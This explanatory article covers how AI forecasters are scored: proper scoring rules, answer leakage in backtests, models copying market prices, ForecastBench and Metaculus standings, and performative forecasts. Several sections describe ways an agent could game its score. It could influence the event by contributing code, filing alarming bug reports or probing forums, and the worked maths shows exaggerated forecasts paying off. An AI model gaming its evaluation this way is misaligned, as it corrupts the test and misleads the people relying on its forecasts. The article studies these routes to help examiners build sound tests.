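# Scoring AI forecasts against future outcomes that the forecaster cannot influence

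## What is scored, and the two ways a forecaster can cheat

In a forecasting test, a person or a machine states the probability of some future event, and an examiner records the forecast and grades it once the event has happened or failed to happen. Meteorologists have argued about how to grade forecasts for well over a century, and many tests still use a formula that one of them, Brier (1950), gave in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. In the past few years, researchers have given the same kind of test to large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots. Ordinary exams work badly on LLMs because they learn from very large collections of text, which may contain the answers. *Held-out timing* avoids this problem by fixing the forecast before the outcome exists, when nobody can have written down the answer.

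The protection comes with a weakness that ordinary exams lack. Nobody can change who won last year's election, but a forecaster may be able to push next year's towards the result it predicted. A good score may then reflect that influence more than foresight.

### One question, from wording to score

A *forecasting question* needs a stated closing date, a stated rule for deciding the answer, and a *resolver*, which is the person, program, data source or instrument that records the answer. An invented example is whether the maintainers of an open-source software library will publish version 3.0 by 30 November. The rule must settle details in advance, such as whether a preview version counts. The resolver in this example is a short script that reads the library's public release page at midnight on the closing date.

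Researchers often use ready-made questions. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) uses 200 questions from forecasting platforms and prediction markets (where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price works as a probability). Another 200 come from data series, for example whether an economic statistic will be above its current value on a later date. Tao, Li and Fan (2026) took the questions in *ForecastGym* from two markets, Polymarket and Kalshi. They dropped questions priced below 10% or above 90%, because they wanted ones that were still uncertain. They also dropped questions due to close within 48 hours and used an LLM to remove those with vague rules.

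Suppose that on 1 November the forecaster answers 0.8. The examiner stores the number and its arrival time. If outsiders must be able to check that nobody changed it later, the examiner needs more than a private file. Before the outcome is known, agents in *Foresight Arena* (2026) commit their predictions to a blockchain, a shared ledger that no participant can secretly rewrite. They reveal the numbers later, and a cryptographic check confirms that each one matches its commitment.

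Forecasting also needs a cutoff, and the question's own deadline is sometimes too late. If the maintainers publish on 9 November, before the deadline, a "forecast" made on the 10th would report something that had already happened. Tao and colleagues end forecasting at the deadline, the start of the event or the market's settlement of the question, whichever comes first.

The next step is *resolution*, when the script reads the release page at midnight on 30 November and records a 1 or a 0. Real questions sometimes fail at this stage. Of the 150 questions in the first batch that Tao and colleagues collected, one was cancelled and five had not yet been settled, which left 144 to score.

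The score itself is one line of arithmetic. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. A forecast of 0.8 costs (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if version 3.0 appears and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. A forecast of 0.5 costs 0.25 either way, which makes 0.25 the natural mark for knowing nothing. On the 144 questions just mentioned, the market prices at the start of collection averaged 0.215, only a little better than that mark, so the traders were far from sure of the answers too. (Brier's own version adds up the squared errors for "rain" and for "no rain", and so runs from 0 to 2. Anyone who compares his figures with modern ones has to halve them.)

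The main alternative is the *log score*, a penalty equal to the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. The forecast of 0.8 receives a penalty of 0.22 if the event happens and 1.61 if it does not. The two rules differ most when a forecaster is nearly certain and wrong. If the event does not happen, the penalty for a forecast of 0.99 is 0.98 under Brier and 4.61 under the log score, and the penalty for a forecast of exactly 1 is 1 under Brier and infinite under the log score. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, point out that the log score is, apart from its sign, the quantity that developers minimise when they train LLMs to predict text.

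### Why honesty pays when the outcome is out of reach

The score uses the squared error because the plain distance between forecast and outcome rewards exaggeration. Suppose a forecaster believes that version 3.0 has a 0.7 chance of appearing in time. Under plain distance, its expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42 if it reports 0.7, but only 0.30 if it reports 1, so it does better by claiming a certainty it does not have. Brier complained of this kind of flaw in the grading schemes of his day. A forecaster could do well by "playing the system", since it is often easier to work out which forecast will score well than to work out the weather.

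Under the squared formula the exaggeration backfires. With the same belief of 0.7:

- reporting 0.7 costs 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 on average;
- reporting 0.9 costs 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25 on average.

In general, if the forecaster believes an event has probability p and reports r, its expected penalty is p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r², which rearranges to (r − p)² + p(1 − p). The first term is the penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only when r = p. The second comes from the event's own uncertainty, and no report can lower it. Honest reporting also minimizes the expected penalty under the log score. For a belief of 0.7, the average penalty is 0.61 for reporting 0.7 and 0.76 for reporting 0.9.

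A scoring rule is *proper* if no report has a higher expected score than the forecaster's true belief, and *strictly proper* if every other report has a lower one. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) gives the standard formulation, in which an expert with beliefs **p** maximizes their expected score by reporting **r** = **p**. The Brier score and the log score are both strictly proper.

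The algebra assumes that the forecaster's report does not change p. This is obviously true of weather forecasts, which are a common example in the early theory. The computer scientist John McCarthy worked on the problem in 1956. In a much later letter, McCarthy (1981) recalled the set-up, in which one pays a weatherman according to the probabilities he gave and the weather that followed. The first difficulty is getting him to state his actual probabilities. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, note that McCarthy stated the assumption in 1956 that "neither the forecaster nor the [principal] can influence the predicted event", where the principal is whoever asks for the forecast. Most later work on scoring rules makes the same assumption without mentioning it.

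McCarthy's letter also considers the opposite case, in which a contractor's actions decide how a business turns out. The payment then has to motivate effort, and he conjectured that only selling the contractor the business would do that fully. So a payment that depends on an outcome gets information from someone who cannot affect the outcome and action from someone who can. A forecaster on the software question could be in either position, and the scoring formula is the same either way.

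A forecaster in the second position can lower its expected penalty without learning anything. If it believes a release has a 0.8 chance and has reported 0.8, its expected penalty is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. If it then raises the chance of a release to 0.9, the expected penalty falls to 0.10. A forecaster with full control over the event can report 1, make the event happen and receive no penalty. Its advantage over an honest forecaster without control is the p(1 − p) term, which is largest at p = 0.5. A filter that keeps only questions with probabilities between 10% and 90% therefore keeps the questions where control gives the largest advantage, between 0.09 and 0.25 each. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) described this problem in company prediction markets, where a market on whether a product will ship successfully can reward an employee for sabotaging it.

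Properness depends on a second assumption, that the forecaster cares only about its score. In Boutilier's example, a mayor will hold a ceremony in the park or in a rented banquet hall, depending on the forecast, and the weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner. The forecaster cannot make it rain but still has a reason to exaggerate the chance of rain. Exaggerating worsens both the forecaster's score and the mayor's decision, though it does not affect the weather or the record of it.

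### Leakage and influence

The parts of the test stand in a simple causal order:

```
event  →  record  →  score  ←  stored forecast  ←  forecaster
```

The event (the release) determines the record (the 1 or 0 that the script writes), and a fixed formula combines the record with the stored forecast to give the score. The record can be wrong. If the release page is down at midnight, the script may write 0 even though the maintainers published in time, and the formula will use that 0. Every arrow in the diagram points towards the score, and none connects the left-hand side with the forecaster in either direction. Cheating means adding an arrow in one of those two directions, whether or not anyone intends it.

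*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* writes the forecaster's target as P(Y(r) = 1 | data(≤ d)), the probability that the answer at the resolution date r is yes, given the data available up to an earlier forecast date d. Anything from before d is fair evidence, however revealing. *Leakage* is information about the outcome that arises after d and reaches the forecaster before it answers. It can come through memory, and *WorldReasoner* (2026) gives the example of a model trained through 2025 that seems to forecast a 2022 election but is recalling the result. It can also come through search. When Tao and colleagues reran their search queries after the markets had settled, using date filters meant to hide later material, the results nearly revealed the outcome for up to 92% of the questions.

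*Influence* is the forecaster's causal effect on the outcome. The forecaster can affect the event, for example by helping to finish version 3.0, or the record of it, by getting the release page changed. It can also affect the score directly if it is able to alter the stored forecast or the scoring program. The forecast itself can have an influence when people read it and react. Maintainers who see a published probability of 0.8 may work harder to meet the date, or relax. Predictions that change the probability of what they predict are called *performative*. Influence can also come from anything else the forecaster does. Boutilier describes the experts in the model of Shi and colleagues as people who report first and can then act to change the odds.

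Whether an examiner has to worry about leakage or influence depends mostly on whether the event is in the past or the future. A past event can no longer be changed, but its outcome can be known, so nearly all the work in a test on past events, a *backtest*, goes into hiding what happened. (The record of the event may still need protection, since a forecaster who can edit the web page the resolver reads can change the recorded outcome.) The outcome of a future event cannot leak because it does not exist yet, but anyone with the means to affect the event can still do so. Held-out timing therefore prevents leakage, but if anything it creates an opportunity for influence, because the forecaster can act during the wait between forecast and resolution.

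An outcome stops counting as future once it exists, which may be some time before anyone announces it. If the maintainers have already built version 3.0 and scheduled it to be released automatically on the 29th, a forecaster with access to their private files could look up the answer.

### The causal gap

A test on future events therefore needs a *causal gap* as well as held-out timing, meaning that neither the forecast nor anything else the forecaster does can change the event, its record or its score. Boeken and colleagues provide most of the formal language. They write P(Y | do(F)) for the distribution of the event Y when someone sets the forecast to F from outside, as an experimenter would. In the simplest case, their condition, *forecast-invariance*, requires this distribution to be the same for every F.

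The "do" is essential because the condition must rule out the forecast influencing the event while still allowing the two to be correlated. Events to which a skilled forecaster gives 0.9 happen far more often than those to which it gives 0.2, and the test is meant to detect this correlation. The condition requires only that if someone had replaced the 0.9 with a 0.2, the chance of the event would have stayed the same.

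Their condition deals with the event and the forecast. A test of an AI system needs the same for the record, R, and for the forecaster's other behaviour, B, which covers every search, message, purchase or line of code before and after the forecast. The causal gap then requires that

P(Y, R | do(F = f, B = b)) = P(Y, R)

for every forecast f and every course of behaviour b that is open to the forecaster. For the score there is one further clause, because the forecast obviously does affect its own score. It may do so only as the stored number that goes into the fixed formula.

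An examiner can't easily check the equation from data, because each question resolves only once, under the one forecast given. The examiner mostly has to argue from the set-up, by asking what the forecaster can affect. A theorem by Boeken and colleagues supports this approach. If we know only which things can affect which, and not how strongly or in what direction, a correct forecast is certain to exist only if no route leads from the forecast to the event. If any route is open, some possible mechanism along it would make every forecast wrong. The equation can still hold by luck if two influences cancel, but nobody can design a test that relies on this. Influence also comes in degrees. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, models it with a parameter α that sets how far the true probability moves towards the forecast, and the classical theory assumes α = 0. Real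 tests can at best come close to zero, so the remaining influence needs to be small compared with the differences in score that the examiner wants to measure.

A model that only answers questions has very few possible behaviours b, because it receives text, returns a number and stops. It can influence the event only through people who read the number, and an examiner can control who reads it.

An *agent*, meaning an LLM inside a software loop that lets it use tools, has many more ways to influence the outcome. Its tools include search engines, a programming environment, and perhaps an e-mail account or money to spend. On the software question, an agent with an account on the project's site could contribute the missing code, or file a bug report alarming enough to delay the release. It could also break the gap through research, without trying to cheat. To improve its forecast, it might ask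 on the project's forum whether version 3.0 is on schedule, and the maintainers, reminded of their date, might hurry or decide to postpone. The tools that make an agent a better forecaster are often the ones that let it influence the event, so an examiner who removes them to protect the gap ends up testing a weaker system than the one people will use.

The agent's motives affect what it is likely to do with an open route to the outcome. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a system that predicts the effects of its own outputs from one that chooses its outputs to bring about those effects. The first kind of system might know that its published forecast will influence people, and report a probability that takes this into account. The causal gap is a stricter requirement in that it excludes this influence even when the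 system doesn't aim for it. It is also weaker, because a system that would manipulate the outcome passes if it has no means of doing so.

Bengio and colleagues also distinguish their predictor, which returns probabilities, from what they call scaffolding, the surrounding code that calls the predictor and may act on its answers. They state that their guarantees for the predictor do not prevent someone from using it as part of an agentic system. The same caution applies to the equation above, because if an examiner counts only the model as the forecaster, the gap can look complete while the scaffolding sends e-mails. B has to include everything that the model and the code around it do between the forecast and the resolution, including anything done through the accounts and permissions that code holds.

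## How timing keeps the answer from the forecaster

A live evaluation asks about events that are still unresolved when forecasts are submitted, so scheduling is much of the work. A well-documented example is ForecastBench, a public benchmark that the Forecasting Research Institute has run since 2024.

### One round of ForecastBench

In *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025), a program collects possible questions every night from nine sources. Four are prediction markets or forecasting sites, such as Polymarket and Metaculus. The other five are datasets, including ACLED, which tracks conflicts and protests around the world, and FRED, which holds economic statistics. The program turns a data series into questions by filling in a template, such as whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% over this month's value by a given date. A language model then removes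 poor-quality questions.

The first round had a due date of 21 July 2024, and the benchmark's rules give the following timetable for it:

- On 11 July, the program drew the questions and noted the current market price or data value for each one. This number is the *freeze value*, and forecasters may see it.
- Human forecasters then started work on a random sample of 200 questions.
- On 20 July, 24 hours before the deadline, teams with LLMs could collect the full set of 1,000.
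- On 28 July, the first data questions came due. The same questions come due again after 30, 90 and 180 days, and after one, three, five and ten years.

The short window for the LLM teams is meant to make it hard to pass off human forecasts as a machine's, since nobody can answer 1,000 questions by hand in a day, and to leave little time to game the test in other ways. Because people and machines had the same deadline, they could read the same news before they answered. Half of the 1,000 questions paired two events and asked for the probability of every combination of outcomes. Each round now has only 250 market questions and 250 data questions.

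The organisers publish the questions, forecasts, outcomes and scoring code, so an outsider can redo the arithmetic but still relies largely on the organisers for the time each file arrived. *Foresight Arena* removes that dependence with its blockchain commitments, which also prevent agents from copying each other because the ledger shows only a scrambled fingerprint of each forecast until the deadline has passed. Such a scheme also needs agents to reveal their forecasts before the outcomes are known, because otherwise an agent could withhold the ones it got wrong. The results in the April 2026 version of *Foresight Arena* come from a simulation, so they show how the scoring behaves but not how well real agents forecast.

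Another method is to restrict the forecaster to evidence that predates the answer. *ForeDreamer* (2026) takes questions from Prophet Arena and FutureX, two other benchmarks of future events, and gives each question its own cutoff time. The agent may search only for material from before the cutoff, whenever the test takes place. This is more convenient than a deadline, but it works only if the search tool enforces the cutoff.

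ForecastBench also scores forecasts every night. A forecast on a market question gets its final score when the platform settles the question. Until then, ForecastBench scores it provisionally against the current crowd forecast. It scores forecasts on data questions against the latest published figures, so a revised statistic can change an old score. A new system appears on the main leaderboard only after 50 days.

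The timetable is less reliable for market questions, because the program drops a question once the platform has settled it, and an event may happen some time before the platform records it. About half of the market questions have a price within 0.05 of 0 or 1. Some of these concern events that were always unlikely, but others are probably practically decided by the time the forecasts arrive.

### The standings from 2024 to 2026

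Human experts outperformed the models in the first comparison. The institute recruited 39 *superforecasters*, people with a long record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, and took the median of their forecasts on each question. The preprint of *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reported a Brier score of 0.093 for the superforecasters on the 200 shared questions and 0.111 for the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A gap of that size would be rare between equally accurate forecasters (p = 0.01). When the conference paper was published, more outcomes were known, and the scores were 0.096 for the superforecasters and 0.122 for the best model (p < 0.001). The median forecast from 500 members of the public scored 0.121, about the same as the best model.

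That result is now out of date. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that in October 2025 the best model scored 0.101 and the superforecasters 0.081, where lower is better. The public's median forecast had fallen from second place to 22nd in a year. The institute expected models to match the superforecasters in late 2026, with an interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

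AI systems seem to have reached parity with superforecasters a little early. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* named systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind whose scores could no longer be distinguished from the superforecasters'. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news on each, and combines the forecasts of several models. It also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no AI system had done before. The test of equal accuracy gave p = 0.41 for Cassi and between 0.14 and 0.16 for the others. High p-values show only that the data can't separate the systems from the superforecasters, and the institute prefers "parity" to "outperformance".

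A larger problem is that the superforecasters last took part in July 2024. They and the newest models have no questions in common, so the institute has to compare them by adjusting for each question's difficulty. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputed the claim of parity on these grounds a week or so later. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services and has an interest in the answer, but the objection is sound, and the institute lists the same weakness among its caveats. The institute has announced a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, in which they and current systems should answer the same questions again.

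Metaculus has already done this in a tournament with a different group of experts. Between January and April 2026, 173 bots forecast on 297 questions, and ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same ones. Metaculus combined the ten best bots into one team and the professionals into another. The bots' average head-to-head score was −1.25 (95% interval −4.87 to 2.37), where zero means a tie, up from −20.03 in the previous comparison, in the second quarter of 2025. Individually, though, nine of the ten professionals outscored every bot. On 5 September 2026, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

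On ordinary questions that resolve within a few months, the best AI systems are now roughly as accurate as the best groups of people. There is much less evidence for other kinds of question. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* also reports that AI forecasters equal or beat top humans on traditional questions, but it describes a test from about a year before in which they did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens. Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute still thought AI forecasters were weaker than top superforecasters on such questions.

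### Copying the crowd

A live test hides the outcome from the forecaster but not what other people expect. A market price from before the forecast date is fair evidence, so a model that just repeats it can score well without any forecasting skill. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that this makes comparisons between an LLM and a human crowd circular. One of their examples is a question on the prediction market Manifold about whether AI would win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. People had been betting on it, and explaining their bets, since May 2023.

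In the early ForecastBench results, seeing the freeze values helped Claude 3.5 Sonnet only on market questions, where the freeze value is a human forecast. It scored 0.107 on those questions with the freeze values in its prompt and 0.133 without them. On data questions, it scored 0.138 either way.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of ForecastBench's public files, calculates what a forecaster would score by only copying the market price in its prompt. ForecastBench now reports scores on the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score). A perfect forecaster gets 100, and one that always answers 50% gets 50. For market questions, ForecastBench first subtracts the squared error of the market price on the due date, so that forecasters get credit only for improving on the market. It then adds back the market's average error over all questions, which was 0.0769 on 11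 August 2026. The superforecasters' error was 0.0173 below the market's, so their index is 100 × (1 − √(0.0769 − 0.0173)), or about 75.6. A forecaster that copied the older price in the prompt would have an error about 0.0076 above the market's, for an index of about 70.9.

| Forecaster | Brier Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own test models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
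| A forecaster that copies the price it saw | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters, July 2024 | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's best system | 76.6 |

The benchmark's organisers run models in simple set-ups for comparison, and outside teams enter stronger ones. Without the price, the organisers' models do barely better than a constant forecast of 50%. Seeing the price improves their scores by about 16 points, but they would do better still if they repeated it unchanged. On the main leaderboard, 204 of 273 entries scored no higher than a forecaster that copied the price would.

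Dominus also compared 527 forecasters with the market price on the due date, which is more accurate than the price in the prompts because it is ten days newer. The market significantly outperformed 442 of them. None did significantly better than the market after correcting for the number of comparisons, although Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close. The superforecasters had also seen the prices, and some wrote in their explanations that they had used them.

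Close agreement with the price doesn't prove that a model copied it, since two good forecasters will often agree. One model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had seen, which is hard to explain except by copying, but most entries have much lower correlations. A stronger test is whether a forecast adds information beyond the price. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint from Vaticinus Research that predates the July standings, applied such a test to 25 rounds of ForecastBench and found that the models' contribution was close to zero and did not grow with scale. The superforecasters' contribution was about ten times as large, but they took part in only one round, which is weak evidence.

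A system that reads the market well may be as accurate as an expert and still be of little use where no market exists, or where the market is wrong. Good Judgment gives the example of Silicon Valley Bank's collapse in 2023, when futures prices moved sharply towards an end to the Federal Reserve's interest rate rises. The superforecasters hardly changed their forecasts and turned out to be right, while a system that followed the market would have moved with it.

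Examiners can deal with copying in several ways. Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots. *Foresight Arena* subtracts each agent's Brier score from that of the market price at the deadline, so an agent that copies that price gets zero. An examiner can also ask questions that no market has priced, but someone has to write them.

### Questions written by machine

Writing good questions is slow, and even professionals often get them wrong. Metaculus has annulled about 8% of its questions, usually because the rule for deciding the answer failed. The company FutureSearch has tried to automate the process from the first idea to the recorded answer. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes the system and a test of it on events from late 2025.

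The system starts with a text that suggests a topic, such as a news article. An LLM agent with web access reads the text and proposes up to seven rough questions, and another agent gives each one an exact rule for resolution. Other agents then check whether the question is interesting, whether it is clearly worded, and whether a machine will be able to find the answer. A question must get the top mark on all three. From 2,500 texts the system produced 14,073 questions, of which 1,499 remained after the checks and the removal of duplicates. Without web access at the first step, models tended to ask about events that had already been called off, or to invent the sources meant to settle the answer.

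Three copies of an agent built on Gemini 3 Pro looked up the answers in January 2026, and a fourth agent, built on Claude Opus 4.5, decided the cases where they disagreed. To check their accuracy, an expert forecaster resolved a random 100 of the questions by hand, taking 13 minutes each on average. Three of the 100 should have been annulled, and the automatic resolver had made four mistakes. To allow for the small sample, the paper's estimates include one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which gives error rates of (3 + 1)/102, or 3.9%, for unsound questions and (4 + 1)/102, or 4.9%, for wrong resolutions. The true rates could plausibly be as low as 1% or as high as 10%.

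Other checks gave worse results. When outside forecasters judged 149 of the questions, they accepted about 75%, called 17% trivial or uninteresting, and rejected 8% as ambiguous or otherwise flawed. The resolver's three Gemini agents would also have annulled none of the 1,499 questions, because they tended to accept a search snippet without checking whether the rules allowed that source.

Errors of this size have a limited effect on a comparison between models. Two of the four mistakes reversed a yes or no answer, and the other two were missed annulments. If 2% of the answers are reversed, a forecaster's average Brier score can rise by at most 0.02, and every forecaster is scored against the same reversed answers. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.134 on these questions, GPT-5 0.149 and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.179, which is the order one would expect. About 29% of the answers were yes, so a forecaster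 that gave a probability of 29% every time would have scored about 0.21.

FutureSearch's agents gathered evidence for every question from the live web between 21 and 27 October 2025, and the models made their forecasts from saved copies of it. Gemini 3 Pro came out near the end of the year, so it forecast later than the others, using research that GPT-5 had done in October and instructions that gave a false date. The saved evidence could not contain the outcomes of events that had not yet happened when it was gathered. The model could still have known some outcomes from its training data, depending on when that data ended, which is one weakness of tests on past events.

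### Why researchers test on the past, and how the answers leak

A live test of a forecast for next year takes a year. Developers want to know today whether a change has improved their system, and the model is often out of date by the time a slow test is finished. In a backtest, the researcher avoids the wait by picking a past date and asking about events that have since been decided. Unlike a live test, a backtest also lets a developer run the same bot on the same question many times with different instructions. The bot starts afresh each time, whereas a person would remember the answer.

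Answers can leak through memory and search, and Paleka and colleagues found that the choice of questions alone can also reveal them.

A forecaster can sometimes infer the answer to a question from the fact that it was included in a backtest. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. A researcher who builds a backtest in 2025 might include the question, since the answer is known to be no. A forecaster that knows it is taking the test in 2025 can infer this without knowing anything about the Queen's health. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the answer could not yet be yes, and the researcher would have left the question out if it were still open.

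A question with a distant deadline can also reveal its answer if it is settled early. If a question asks whether Sudan will have a civil war before 2036, a yes can be confirmed at any time, but a no can't be confirmed until 2036. If a question of this form has been settled before its deadline, the answer must be yes. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one widely used dataset had been settled early in this way. In a second dataset, at least 10% were trivial for a forecaster that knew when they had been resolved.

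The remedy is to keep a question only if either answer could have been confirmed by the date of the test. This removes questions, which are often scarce already, but it prevents the leak completely. The usual rule, that a question must have opened before the chosen date and must be settled by now, is not enough.

A related problem affects questions written from news reports after the event. Newspapers report what happened far more often than what failed to happen, and in detail that nobody would have thought to ask about. One dataset includes a question about whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street. Paleka and colleagues estimate, subjectively by their own admission, that over 90% of that dataset's questions are this odd. Even weak classifiers could get more than 80% of its yes-or-no questions right from such clues. Some researchers add altered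 versions of each question with the opposite answer, which helps balance yes and no answers but leaves the odd level of detail in place. FutureSearch's system also starts from news but avoids the problem by writing its questions before the events.

Most forecasting systems search for news, and in a backtest the search must return only what was online by the forecast date. Search engines offer a date filter, but it often fails. Website owners may update a page and leave the old date on it, an old article may appear beside a sidebar of current headlines, or the engine may guess the date wrong. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese organisation that won the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize, and limited the results to January–September 2024. They got a page dated 14 January that mentioned the prize, which the committee did not announce until October. Tao and colleagues reran date-filtered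 searches, and their results suggest that such cases are common.

Search results can leak later information even when every page is correctly dated, because the search engine ranks old pages by what is now known to matter. Searches for "wuhan" limited to the time before December 2018 prominently showed the city's Institute of Virology, which few people outside the field had heard of then. A forecaster that sees the institute ranked so highly in results for a city of many millions may guess that something is going to happen there.

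Filtering the search results with another model catches the obvious leaks but misses some, and it can also make the forecaster look too good. A page that was updated after the event may have said something different beforehand that would have misled the forecaster. Because the filter removes the page, the forecaster never sees the misleading version and does better than it would have at the time. A safer method is to search a fixed archive of pages with reliable dates. To keep later information out of the ranking as well, the researcher can rank pages by counting matching words or use a ranking model that is itself old enough. Both options make the search worse, so the test understates what a forecaster with a modern search engine could do.

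Saving the results of live searches, as FutureSearch did, avoids both leaks. But the saving has to start before the outcomes are known, and later models have to use the searches that earlier models ran, so the score is a weak measure of how well a new model does its own research.

Numbers can also reveal later information if they have been revised. In 2002 the energy company Enron restated its profits for 1998 to 2001, and many databases kept only the corrected figures. A backtest that used them would give a forecaster in 2000 a warning that no investor had at the time.

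A model's training data may include information about events after its *knowledge cutoff*, the date that developers usually state for the end of that data, although researchers often assume that it doesn't. Developers give the date to warn users that the model may be out of date, and they don't promise that the data contains nothing newer. The date may also apply only to the main body of text. Developers later collect people's ratings of the model's answers and use them in training, and these ratings can contain traces of newer events.

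Paleka and colleagues asked a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 when President Biden had met President Xi that year. It replied that it knew of no meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November, and the place. The White House had announced the meeting only on 8 November, after the stated cutoff. They caution that the model may have guessed, because newspapers were already discussing a visit in October. Still, a model's denial that it knows something is clearly weak evidence that it doesn't.

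The instructions that a developer adds to a chatbot can also reveal later events to the model. Anthropic reportedly told Claude in its instructions that Donald Trump had taken office on 20 January 2025, although the model's training data ended in November 2024. A researcher who tests the model through the public chat service may give it this kind of information without noticing.

The strict remedy is to use only events from after the model's release and to check that neither the model nor its instructions have changed since. A weaker version is to leave a buffer of a few months after the stated cutoff. Developers now release models much sooner after the cutoff, so the two rules give increasingly similar dates. These restrictions remove much of the reason for a backtest. On the day a new model comes out, the strict rule leaves no past events to test it on, and a researcher who wants to know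 how well it forecasts the next three months has to wait almost as long as in a live test.

### Decided but not yet published

Live tests can still leak when an outcome is settled before it becomes public, as with a version 3.0 that is finished but not yet released. The Metaculus tournament included a question on how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter of 2026. The number was fixed when the quarter ended on 31 March, but outsiders had to wait for the company to announce it. A forecast made between those dates would look like any other on a leaderboard, even though some Tesla employees could have looked up the answer by then.

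Similarly, a question about official statistics may come due seven days after the forecast but concern a month that ended before the forecast was made. The statisticians may already have the figure in a draft report, while everyone else is estimating something that has already happened.

Questions about results that are fixed but not yet published are safer in one respect: an agent that could order cars in March cannot change the first-quarter total in April. These questions are a good choice if the examiner worries more about what an agent might do than about what it might find out. The record still needs protection from tampering until publication. Whoever holds the figure could protect it by publishing a fingerprint of the result on the day they have it, as the agents in *Foresight Arena* do with their forecasts.

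The answer can leak before it is officially published. An AI agent with a browser might find a report that someone uploaded early at an easily guessed address. It can also learn the answer indirectly from market prices. Suppose a polling firm finishes its interviews on Thursday and publishes the results on Saturday morning, while traders bet on which candidate will lead the poll. If someone who has seen the results places a large bet an hour before publication, the price moves, and every model that copies the price benefits from the inside information. The examiner sees only that the models were right. No one could tell from the bet alone that it came from an insider, because people also make large bets on hunches, and some of them win.

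To keep the answer from the forecaster, an examiner has to set the deadline by when the outcome is fixed, not when it is announced. For the car question, that means no later than the end of March. For the poll, it means before the interviews begin, since the firm can already learn a good deal about the result from the first day's answers.

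## When issuing the forecast changes the outcome

A forecaster that has no tools, accounts or money and can only answer questions can still change the outcome for version 3.0 of the software library if the maintainers read its published forecasts. The usual argument that honesty gets the best score then no longer holds.

After the forecaster issues the forecast p, the event has probability f(p). The classical theory assumes that f is constant. If it isn't, its slope measures the forecast's influence. A slope of 0.2 means that raising the forecast by ten percentage points raises the event's probability by two. A forecast is a *fixed point* if f(p) = p, which means that it is still accurate after people have reacted to it.

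### Why a small exaggeration pays

Suppose a forecaster announces a probability p of a release, and the maintainers' reaction makes the actual chance 0.56 + 0.2p. The forecast is accurate only if p = 0.56 + 0.2p, which gives p = 0.56/0.8 = 0.7, or 70%.

To find the forecast with the best score, take the formula for the expected Brier penalty, (r − p)² + p(1 − p), and put f(p) in place of the fixed probability:

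C(p) = (p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p)) = p² + f(p)(1 − 2p).

The forecaster can now reduce the event's own uncertainty, f(p)(1 − f(p)), by pushing the event's chance away from 50%. In the example,

C(p) = p² + (0.56 + 0.2p)(1 − 2p) = 0.6p² − 0.92p + 0.56.

The derivative is 1.2p − 0.92, which is zero at p = 0.767. The forecaster therefore gets its best expected score by forecasting about 77%, which gives the event a 71% chance.

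Now let the maintainers react twice as strongly, with f(p) = 0.42 + 0.4p. The accurate forecast is still 70%, since 0.42/0.6 = 0.7, but the penalty becomes

C(p) = p² + (0.42 + 0.4p)(1 − 2p) = 0.2p² − 0.44p + 0.42.

Its derivative, 0.4p − 0.44, is negative for every p between 0 and 1, so the penalty keeps falling until the forecast reaches 100%.

| Reaction to the forecast | Forecast | Chance afterwards | Expected penalty |
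|---|---|---|---|
| f(p) = 0.56 + 0.2p | 70% (accurate) | 70% | 0.210 |
| f(p) = 0.56 + 0.2p | 77% (best score) | 71% | 0.207 |
| f(p) = 0.42 + 0.4p | 70% (accurate) | 70% | 0.210 |
| f(p) = 0.42 + 0.4p | 100% (best score) | 82% | 0.180 |

The forecast of 100% is 18 points too high, which adds 0.18² = 0.032 to the expected Brier score. But issuing it also lowers the event's uncertainty from 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 to 0.82 × 0.18 = 0.148, which subtracts 0.062. The net improvement of 0.03 is larger than the gap of 0.02 between the best model and the superforecasters on ForecastBench in October 2025. With the weaker reaction, the improvement is less than 0.003, which few tests could detect.

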